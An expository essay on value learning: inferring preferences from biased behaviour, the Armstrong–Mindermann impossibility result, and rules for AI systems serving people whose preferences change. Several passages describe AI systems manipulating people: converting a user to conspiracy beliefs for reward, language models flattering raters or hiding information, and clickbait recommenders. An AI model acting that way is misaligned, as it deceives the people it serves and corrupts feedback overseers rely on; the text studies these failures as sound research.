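Evans and colleagues built two systematic errors into the model, false beliefs and the uneven discounting that makes people reverse their plans. Their characters walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to another branch slightly nearer her starting point. If she had wanted the café most when she reached the donut shop, she would have kept walking. Her route makes sense if she planned to eat at the café and failed to foresee the temptation. They call such a person *naive*. Beth is *sophisticated*, meaning she can predict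 her future choices, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

To infer what someone wants from a route, the algorithm compares many hypothetical people who differ in their utilities for the restaurants, their beliefs about which are open, how strongly they discount, how noisy their choices are, and their type (naive, sophisticated, or not impatient at all). It calculates how probable the observed route would be for each of them and applies Bayes' rule. From Alice's route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, since otherwise she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist a donut at close range. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed and she didn't know it, she may have been heading there, with the café as her second choice.

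Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen trips suggesting that the walker liked the café best, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 participants who had not seen those trips wrote their own explanations. For each route, the three explanations that the algorithm rated highest were also the three that participants gave most often. Both the algorithm and the participants gave more weight to false beliefs and plain preferences than to temptation.

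In the third experiment, participants saw a walker eat at the donut shop twice and at the café once. An algorithm that ignored time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts, whereas the full model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. Of the 50 participants, 27 (54%) said the walker preferred the café. That split could easily be chance, but if participants had simply counted visits, they would all have said donuts.

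These experiments compare the algorithm's inferences with human judgements because the walkers are invented and have no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues said that finding another standard was a priority for later work.

Errors can help an algorithm infer preferences, provided that it models the errors correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they value more, so the move reveals nothing about which they prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the reward they value more, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference from that choice.

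### One behaviour, several explanations

The walkers' possible biases came from a short list, and the walkers were all assumed to be trying, more or less competently, to get what they wanted. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without these assumptions. They divided a person into a *reward function* $R$, what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$.

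Armstrong's forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the difficulty with a simple agent. The agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and an outsider controls a third, X. Each turn the agent presses one of its buttons, starting with 0 and switching whenever the outsider presses X. It shuts off after a large number of turns. This describes its behaviour completely but leaves open what the agent wants.

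| Reward | Planner | What pressing X does |
|---|---|---|
| pressing button 0 | rational except when X overrides it | comparable to coercive brain surgery, until a second press undoes it |
| pressing button 1 | rational except when X has not yet freed it | releases the agent from an annoying social obligation |
| pressing 0 or 1, depending on X | always rational | changes which button gives the agent pleasure |
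| avoiding whichever button it presses | always does what it wants least | changes which button it hates |
| nothing | follows the routine regardless of reward | changes the routine |

Every row predicts the same response to every possible sequence of presses, so no experiment with the buttons could rule one out.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the same is true of any behaviour. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that a lack of data can't be the problem. At least three explanations always fit:

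1. The person is perfectly rational and maximises the kind of function that Shah gave for a twitching robot, with a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
2. The person is perfectly anti-rational and has the opposite reward. They get −1 for what they do and 0 for anything else, and always choose the action with the lowest reward.
3. The person has a reward of zero for everything, and a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is.

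The planner in the third explanation ignores the reward, so we can replace the zero reward function with any other. Therefore every reward function fits every behaviour, given a suitable planner.

An assistant can't protect itself by choosing a cautious action either. Suppose one possible reward function gives 1 for the best action and −1 for the worst, and another reverses the sign of every reward. An action that earns $v$ under the first earns $-v$ under the second, so it falls short of the best by $1-v$ under the first and $1+v$ under the second. The larger shortfall is at least 1, and the worst possible shortfall is 2, so every action risks at least half the worst possible shortfall. Mindermann and Armstrong take the general version of this argument from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

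### Preferring the simplest explanation

Mindermann and Armstrong found that preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't help to rule out ones that seem bizarre, such as that a person always does the opposite of what they want. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

Running any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour produces that behaviour, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The programs for the three explanations above are very close to this minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann's earlier version, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), gives the code for them. Given a program that outputs what the person does, a few more lines define a reward of 1 for doing it and a planner that picks the action with the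 highest reward. Changing "highest" to "lowest" and reversing the sign of the reward gives the anti-rational person.

The explanation that most of us would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Behaviour alone doesn't determine either. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number shifts how much people will then pay for something, and the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A good explanation has to separate the effect of the bias on each price from the effect of liking chocolate. Mindermann and Armstrong offer only informal arguments that such an explanation is longer, and call the claim a conjecture.

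Suppose we explain someone's choices with a reward, which represents what they want, and a planner, which describes how they act on it. If we reverse both, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only about two minus signs longer, whatever the length of the original. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by assuming that simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. This requirement seems reasonable, though anyone who already knew which explanation to favour could build that knowledge into the language.

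### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

If behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to identify which choices are errors, a further assumption is needed. Mindermann and Armstrong call it a *normative assumption* and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be.

What people say about their own choices can help distinguish their errors from their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a contestant at a spelling bee who has to spell "normative". He says "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. Almost anyone would infer that he wanted to spell the word correctly. But his reaction is also behaviour, so an AI system needs the assumption that embarrassment is evidence about goals. A system that takes this assumption too literally could keep him away from spelling bees to reduce his embarrassment. People's judgements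 about their own rationality also change. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answers to the Allais problem were rational. Participants disagreed, and some switched sides after hearing an argument.

People also share intuitions about each other. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave us machinery for empathy, which we use both to predict other people and to work out what they want. Because we have roughly the same machinery, our judgements of each other tend to agree, and they feel like observations. An AI system without this machinery could predict people perfectly and still regard them as fully rational. Shared intuitions seem reliable for spelling bees and donut shops but are less reliable elsewhere. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically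 different ways.

We could also look at how someone arrived at a choice. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* argued that an agent has a reward function if it works by predicting the consequences of its actions and picking the one with the highest score, as a chess computer does. The two-button agent doesn't work this way, so on this view it makes no more sense to ask what it wants than to ask what a retractable pen wants. Armstrong replied that many human values behave much like the agent's buttons, because random considerations sway them. He also asked whether a chess program that holds on to its bishops wants to keep them, or wants to win and overestimates their value. We could read the whole program and still have to decide which description to use.

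For people, such evidence is most useful when the error comes from not knowing or not noticing something. If an eye tracker shows that the shopper never looked at the bottom shelf, we have good reason not to infer that she prefers the tea she chose to the tea there. Such evidence is less useful for temptation. A brain scan might show that the smoker's craving and his wish to quit are different processes, but we couldn't learn from it which one to satisfy.

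The remaining approach is to trust choices more when people make them under good conditions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a version of this to robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot asks the demonstrator to pay attention to a particular feature of the task, and its algorithm then gives that feature a higher $b$ in the new demonstrations than in the original ones. The designers chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated people. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed relying on experience instead. Suppose a toddler chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, she eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume only that people learn, we can infer that she prefers the cupcake. This assumption is weaker than full rationality and fits toddlers well. But a smoker also settles on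 cigarettes after many repetitions, so we still have to decide which kinds of experience improve a choice.

For the toddler, all four approaches would probably give the same answer, and an assistant could act on it with some confidence. They can give different answers for the Allais choices. A person may give extra weight to certainty after careful thought, fully understand the arithmetic and feel no regret, while a decision theorist insists that this is a mistake. In such a case, part of the utility function attributed to the person depends on which assumption the modeller picks.

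### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI system could learn a person's planner instead of taking it from a list. They couldn't avoid all assumptions, so they looked for weak ones. They always assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then added one of two assumptions, either that we already know what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

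They used simulated demonstrators who moved around randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were perfect planners. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation, and every type also came in a version with added noise. With 8,000 demonstrations, a neural network learned how a demonstrator planned, and the researchers worked backwards from the network to the rewards. They scored each inferred reward function by how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect by following it. These are the averages over all the demonstrators:

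| Assumption about the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| plans well, with noisy choices | 79.7% |
| learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| learned planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| learned planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning how the demonstrator plans worked better than assuming the wrong planner. Assuming perfect planning did especially badly when the demonstrator's only fault was random noise. It then earned 8.5% of the maximum, compared with 90.7% for assuming noisy choices.

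The last row of the table shows Mindermann and Armstrong's problem in practice. When the demonstrator was perfect, this version predicted 72% of moves correctly in new grids, compared with 64% for the next best method. But the reward function it inferred was almost worthless, because the method had found a combination of planner and reward that matched the demonstrator's behaviour but not the demonstrator's goals.

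Learning a planner also introduced errors, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, an exact model of planning recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the two learned versions recovered about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility, and that AI systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. They expected better networks to narrow the gap, and networks have improved a great deal since 2019. But the method would still need the two assumptions, and because the experiment involved no real people, it doesn't show how well those assumptions fit them.

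### Slightly wrong error models

No error model will fit people exactly, so it matters how much a small mismatch distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the exact conditions under which a wrong model does no harm, assuming unlimited data. If we only want to learn which behaviour would be best for the person, an algorithm that uses the noisy-choice model succeeds as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally, even if the exact probabilities don't follow the model's formula. The second condition is mostly technical, and most sensible algorithms could probably do without it.

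If the algorithm also has to learn how the person ranks all the inferior ways of behaving, it can be wrong only about the value of $b$. An algorithm that assumes perfect choices can't learn the full ranking, whether or not its assumption is true. If someone always picks curry, we can infer that it is her favourite but not whether she likes pasta more than soup. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same conditions for the noisy-choice model.

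The smoker fails even the weaker condition, because what he does most often isn't what he thinks best. Anyone whose bias usually determines their choice fails it for the same reason.

The standard models also fail if they assume the wrong discount rate or are wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose a woman can see a film tonight, worth 50 to her, or go to a concert tomorrow, worth 80. She discounts by half for each day of waiting, so the concert is worth 40 to her now and the film is ahead by 10. An algorithm knows that the film is worth 50 and correctly infers from her choices that the gap is 10, but it assumes that she discounts by only a tenth a day. It looks for a concert value $x$ such that

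$$50 - 0.9x = 10,$$

and gets about 44. If both events were on the same evening, an assistant that used this value would book the film, although she would much rather go to the concert. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct rate to produce a nearly correct reward, but left the question open.

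Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measured how large the errors can get. To compare two reward functions, they used a distance that ignores the overall scale of the rewards and is zero only when both functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. Adding up the differences between the functions' numbers wouldn't work, because the total can be tiny even when the rankings are opposite, as when one function gives tea 0.001 and coffee 0 and the other gives tea 0 and coffee 0.001. They concluded that a very mild mismatch between the assumed and the actual error model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, as measured by this distance.

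Suppose a drinker would pick tea 51% of the time, but a small bias that the model leaves out lowers the figure to 49%. The inferred ranking then reverses, which is the largest error possible with two options. This does her little harm if she is nearly indifferent. But a patient choosing between two drugs might also split 51 to 49 because he can't make sense of the leaflets, and a reversed ranking could be disastrous for him. The percentages are the same in both cases, so only an outside assumption about $b$ can tell them apart.

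The inferred preferences also depend on which options the algorithm assumes the person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption can be catastrophic.

More recent papers offer guarantees under stronger conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the objective. This means that the noisy-choice model fits their behaviour in every training environment with a reward function close to the true one. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's slightly mistaken objective would, apart from error due to limited data. If the algorithm assumes the wrong $b$, the inferred reward is a scaled version of the true one. The guarantee doesn't cover people who never vary their choices, because the method uses variation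 in choices to infer how much more someone likes one option than another.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal performance, without requiring any of them to be optimal or specifying what kind of errors they make. The algorithm keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Using several demonstrators with different weaknesses can narrow this set considerably, and the paper bounds how far the remaining functions can be from those under which an ideal demonstrator would be optimal. Someone must set the limits, which requires already having some idea of how well each demonstrator performs.

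Other guarantees concern the algorithm's mistakes rather than the person's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the error in the inferred reward into an error in estimating how the person behaves and an error in estimating the long-run value of actions. The bound multiplies the first error by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers learning from comparisons when the algorithm observes only part of the situation and must estimate the rest. The resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the estimation error, so halving the bias requires cutting that error to about a quarter. Neither result helps if the algorithm treats the smoker's behaviour as what he wants,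 even if it measures that behaviour perfectly.

### Underdetermined or absent

Mindermann and Armstrong's result, that an AI system can't work out what to maximise from behaviour alone, doesn't support the irregularity objection, because it applies equally to consistent people. A person with complete, transitive and unchanging preferences behaves exactly like an anti-rational person with the opposite preferences. Step 3 is the claim that inconsistent people lack something that consistent people have, and a theorem that applies equally to both can't establish that. Inconsistency only makes the problem harder to ignore, because it rules out the easiest assumption to add to the behavioural evidence, that people always do what they most want.

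Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that a person's preferences are an interpretation others adopt for some purpose rather than a fact about the person. In a discussion under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter called Veedrac disagreed and compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and simplicity doesn't favour either choice, yet some things are objectively hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac argued, it would be factually wrong to deny that he preferred a happy life to one of pure agony, however many reward functions fitted his behaviour. Armstrong answered that an outside observer wouldn't find any specific preferences in us objectively, but that it is enough for us to have them from our own perspective, if we can get an AI system to interpret us as we interpret each other.

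Veedrac's comparison is persuasive for agony, because we know what pain is like as well as how people in pain behave. It is less persuasive for the graduate's choice between law and music, where she may have no feeling that settles the matter. The two of them disagree about what preferences are, but not about whether an AI system could serve them. On both views, value learning has a target once we bring in the right assumptions, but the system can't find it from behaviour alone.

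The reply that people have stable preferences but make mistakes is weak if any choice can count as a mistake, because we can then attribute a stable ranking to anyone, whatever they choose. The eater with circular tastes might really prefer curry to pasta and pasta to soup, and be mistaken when she picks soup over curry. But the mistake might equally be in one of her other two choices, and each possibility gives a different ranking. The noisy-choice model is more restricted, because her circular choices would count as evidence against it.

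Something apart from her choices may still mark one of them as a mistake. She may regret the soup, or not have known that the curry was fresh, or stop choosing soup once she has tried both a few times. Then she probably had a ranking all along, and an assistant should follow it. But if she knows all three meals well, is in no hurry and stands by every choice, none of the outside assumptions identifies an error, and calling one of her choices a mistake would assume a ranking that she doesn't have.

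## Choosing for someone whose preferences will change

An assistant that makes plans for someone whose preferences change has to decide whether to use this year's utility function or next year's, even if those preferences are never circular.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Each instruction is clear and gives the assistant something to optimise on her behalf, which would not be possible if step 3 of the irregularity objection were right. The difficulty is that the two instructions conflict.

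The assistant can also influence Alice's future preferences. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and be content, though the prospect would have horrified her when she made the first request.

### When the assistant can change the person

To the usual set-up of reinforcement learning, which has one fixed reward function, Carroll and colleagues add a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which covers everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. When the world is in state $s$ and the AI takes action $a$, the world and the person move to new states with probability

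$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a),$$

so an action can change the person as well as the world.

Each reward function can score any action at any time, including times when the person is in a different cognitive state. This is realistic, since a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should do with his car keys when he is drunk.

A *policy* specifies what the AI does in each situation, and it is optimal with respect to a cognitive state $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total of $R_\theta$. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. If one policy is optimal with respect to all of them, the person's changes of mind don't affect what the AI should do.

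Their main example is Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as his usual self or returns him to it. These are his scores for a single step:

| | Showing him conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| usual Bob | −100 | 10 |
| converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

The usual Bob doesn't want to see such material even if he comes to believe it, and the converted Bob wants to see it even if he stops believing it. Over three steps, the totals are:

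| Scored by | Always showing | Never showing |
|---|---|---|
| usual Bob | −300 | 30 |
| converted Bob | 300 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

The situation is normatively ambiguous because the best policy by one Bob's scores is the worst by the other's. In the last row, Bob hates the first conspiracy theory, but it converts him and he enjoys the rest. Over $H$ steps, always showing him conspiracy theories gives a total reward of $100(H-2)$, and never showing them gives $10H$. An AI system that maximises his moment-by-moment reward will therefore leave him alone if it plans two steps ahead (0 against 20) and convert him if it plans three or more.

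Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two cognitive states, where the AI can reliably cause a permanent change from the first to the second. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that maximises moment-by-moment reward will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss from changing the person.

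AI systems can change people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. It also cites a 2024 study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

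### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue for someone like Bob. They test them on several invented people. One is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to, and once he became a poet he would hate it. Another is a news reader who at first enjoys clickbait more than proper news, but then becomes disillusioned and enjoys everything less.

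Seven of the rules give these results, if Bob starts out as his usual self:

| Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| those he has at the start | left alone | made a poet | clickbait |
| those he has at each moment | converted | left alone | news, then clickbait at the last step |
| those he has at the end | converted | made a poet until the last step | news |
| those he would have had without the AI | left alone | made a poet | clickbait |
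| those at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter them | left alone | left alone | news |
| those he has now, looking one step ahead | left alone | made a poet | clickbait |
| all those he could come to have | left alone | left alone | news |

The eighth rule uses one chosen cognitive state throughout, so its results depend on the choice.

Going by a person's *initial* preferences removes one incentive to manipulate them, since the AI will go on using those preferences even if the person's change. It can still lead the AI to change the person in ways they later dislike. Derek's initial preferences are for a life that would change him, so an assistant that follows them will make him a poet and keep him one, although by then he scores each step of it at −10. Another example is a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims to, so an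 assistant can get him to two by frightening him into aiming for three. This fully meets his original standard, but he still falls short of his new one and is now also anxious about dehydration, so his own score drops from −1 to −5.

This rule can also lock in a person's existing preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers learned his reward function, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him again if he drifted away from those beliefs. Relearning his preferences every year might not help, because the AI would have maintained the preferences he reported.

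People often judge better in hindsight, which is the argument for using their *final* preferences. But this gives the AI an incentive to influence what those preferences will be. It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, since the converted Bob approves of what it did. It keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he admires poets again when he looks back. Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this rule, because raters usually judge an answer after reading it. A language model can then score well by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

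Recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the rule that uses people's *current* preferences at each moment. This rule serves Derek well, since he would be miserable as a poet, but it converts Bob once the system plans three steps ahead.

Two of the rules rely on what would have happened without the AI. The first uses the preferences the person would have had at each moment without it. Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so the assistant still pushes him into it. The second forbids the AI to change how the person's preferences develop, and has it serve whatever those preferences are. The second rule handles all three people sensibly, but in most of the examples it permits only inaction, and it would stop a tutor from giving a pupil a taste for mathematics. Both rules also require estimating how someone would have developed without the system, which is hard when the person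 has used it every day for years.

An AI that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change someone's preferences for a later reward. It leaves Bob alone, but it serves clickbait because it doesn't count the reader's later disillusionment. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon can remove the incentive to serve clickbait, but it can also create an incentive to change people's preferences.

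The *privileged* rule treats one cognitive state as the right one, such as the preferences a person would have if they were better informed, and uses it throughout. Someone has to decide which state to privilege. If they chose Derek's ambitious state, he would still end up an unhappy poet.

### A veto for every possible self

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Philosophers often speak of a person's *selves*, meaning the person as they are at different times or might become. Under this rule, the AI may follow a policy $\pi$ only if every self that the person could reach expects it to be at least as good as doing nothing:

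$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad\text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

A policy passes if none of the person's possible selves would rather the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. The AI may still influence what the person wants. For example, a maths tutor can change what a pupil enjoys, as long as none of the pupil's possible selves would rather the tutor had done nothing.

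But the more the selves disagree, the fewer policies the rule allows. Showing Bob a single conspiracy theory leaves his usual self 110 points worse off than doing nothing would, so the AI can never do it. This is the right answer for Bob, but in other cases inaction may be a bad policy and still the only one the rule allows. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

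The veto extends to selves who will never exist. If an assistant could turn someone into an opponent of vaccines, that opponent is a reachable self and can block a reminder about a flu jab, even if the assistant would never do so. A more persuasive assistant can reach more selves, so it needs more permissions before it acts.

The rule can also be too permissive. Carroll and colleagues say that it harms no self by construction, but it lets the assistant frighten the man who drinks too little water. His original self prefers two units a day to one. So does the anxious self, who wants three and regards two as closer. The anxiety doesn't count against the plan because the anxious self has it whichever amount he drinks, so it cancels out when he compares the two. This comparison leaves out whether he would rather not have become anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions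 score actions and can't directly express a preference about which self to become.

### Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. If it does, she becomes energetic, is glad it nudged her, and wants it to do so in future even when she is tired and objects. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers as Bob's. The tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while the energetic Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

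Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities of change can deliver both, because they are identical in the two cases. (One could also think that Diana has a right to her evening on the sofa, in which case the two examples don't conflict.)

Mindermann and Armstrong showed that we can't infer what someone wants from their behaviour without making a normative assumption. In Bob's and Diana's cases, we already know what each wants in every state of mind, but we still need an assumption about which change to respect, and better methods of learning preferences can't supply it.

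Diana's change is usually called legitimate and Bob's illegitimate. Keswani and colleagues, who measured how people's answers about kidney patients shifted over two weeks, also make this distinction. They suggest that developers could reweight a person's answers to follow a legitimate change, and use training methods that tolerate noise when the answers merely fluctuate. But developers would first have to know why the person's answers had changed.

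### Adding the person's state to the outcome

As with seasonal tastes in food, we could try describing Bob's outcomes more fully and scoring "a conspiracy theory shown to the usual Bob" separately from "a conspiracy theory shown to the converted Bob".

Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule that scores complete histories, including any rule that maximises a total, can be formally rewritten as an ordinary decision problem with one fixed reward function, even when the person's preferences change. In the rewritten problem, the current state includes everything that has happened so far, including all of the person's cognitive states. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the rule's score for the whole history. The same policies are optimal under the rule and in the rewritten problem.

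This doesn't help us choose a rule. We still have to score "a conspiracy theory shown to the usual Bob", which the usual Bob would score at −100 and the converted Bob at 100. If we always use the score of the Bob who is present at the time, we are using the moment-by-moment rule, which leads to converting him.

Someone who likes soup in winter and salad in summer doesn't have this problem, because even in a heatwave they would say that soup is right for winter. The two Bobs disagree about every combination, so a more detailed description would make their disagreement more precise without resolving it.

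### Parfit on wishes that a person has given up

Carroll and colleagues adapted their reluctant poet from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it, and that he has since lost the desire entirely. Most people would say that he now has no reason to write poems.

Many wishes no longer count once a person loses them, because they were conditional on the person still having them. Someone who plans to have ice cream this afternoon usually wants it only if they still feel like it then. An ambition needn't be conditional in this way, and neither need a wish about one's funeral, which we tend to respect even though the person no longer wants anything.

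Parfit used past desires to challenge the idea that a rational person should care equally about every part of their life. If the wish the man had when he was young doesn't count now because he no longer has it, then the wishes he will have in twenty years seem not to count either, since he doesn't have those now. Someone who dismisses past wishes but defers to future ones needs a reason for treating them differently.

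A case from the same book is closer to Alice's. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He expects to lose his ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. In middle age he does ask her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might see her promise as made to the young man, so the older man can't release her from it.

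Her position is hard to dismiss, but few people would want an assistant to take Alice's first instruction so seriously. The nobleman's ideals were central to who he was, and he foresaw exactly how he would change, whereas Alice might just have recovered. If these reactions are sound, an assistant that applied one rule to both cases, such as always obeying the earlier request, would get at least one of them badly wrong.

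### Pettigrew's weights

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argues that someone whose values change should choose by combining the utilities of their past, present and expected future selves, each with a weight. If $u_i(A)$ is the utility that self $i$ gives to option $A$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one, the option's overall value is

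$$\sum_i w_i\,u_i(A).$$

Tomašev and colleagues cite this as part of the philosophical case against freezing people's preferences at one moment.

The formula is easy to apply when a person's preferences will change in the same way whatever they choose. A woman has to pick a home for the next twenty years. She now rates a flat in the city 8 and a cottage 4, but she is confident that in ten years she will rate the flat 3 and the cottage 9, wherever she lives. If she weights her present and future ratings equally, the flat gets 5.5 and the cottage 6.5, so she should take the cottage. If she gives her present ratings more than 60% of the weight, she should take the flat. She has to use her judgement to set the weights, but once she has set them, she has a best option.

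Bob is a harder test. We can use the three-step totals, with weight $w$ on the usual Bob and the rest on the converted one. Always showing him conspiracy theories is better than never showing them if

$$-300w + 300(1-w) > 30w - 300(1-w),$$

which holds whenever $w$ is below about 0.65. With equal weights, the totals are 0 and −135, so the system should convert him.

The result also depends on the units we use for each self's utility, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves arbitrary. Suppose we halve all the converted Bob's scores, which changes none of his preferences. With equal weights, always showing now gets −75 and never showing gets −60, so the system should leave him alone. To use the weights, we need some way to compare how much the two Bobs care.

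Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that if the usual Bob really hates the idea of conversion, he should have scored it far below −100. But if he may adjust his scores to get the result he wants, so may the converted Bob, and each could keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's without end.

We also have to decide which selves get a weight. If the system leaves Bob alone, the converted Bob will never exist, so perhaps his preferences shouldn't count. We could count only the selves that would exist under each policy, in proportion to how long they last. Never showing then scores 30. Always showing scores $\tfrac13(-300)+\tfrac23(300)=100$, since Bob is his usual self for one step out of three. Always showing scores higher again, and the gap grows with the number of steps. People weighing their own future selves have some protection from this, because they can decide that a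 self produced by manipulation deserves no weight. An assistant that controls which selves come about needs the same exclusion built in, and somebody has to define what counts as manipulation.

It can also be hard to predict what a future self will prefer. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that certain experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't grasp beforehand. By contrast, the woman choosing a home could estimate what she would think of the cottage.

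### Governing change instead of fixing a target

Some researchers have proposed regulating how AI systems influence people's preferences, without naming one set of preferences as the target. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the veto for every possible self often reduces to inaction, since doing nothing always passes. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable. In their scheme, the AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

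1. It mustn't create too much lasting conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values.
2. At the end of the period, the person shouldn't greatly regret how things went.
3. The person's preferences mustn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor.
4. Factual errors that feed into the person's preferences mustn't grow on average.
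5. When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The constraints can distinguish Bob from Diana because they depend on information that isn't in the scores. Converting Bob gives him false beliefs, which the fourth constraint forbids. Nudging Diana needn't deceive her, and she is glad of it afterwards. The second constraint protects Derek, who would regret becoming a poet.

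These constraints are less useful when nobody has made a factual mistake. A chatbot might gradually talk a contented conservative into being a contented socialist, or the reverse, using only true statements. The convert would have no regrets or inner conflict. Only the third constraint could rule this out, and only if the designers set the limit low enough. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the baseline and the measures of distance open, and admit that other constraints might be equally defensible. They also point out that limiting departures from a person's existing course is the wrong aim if that course is one of addiction or violence.

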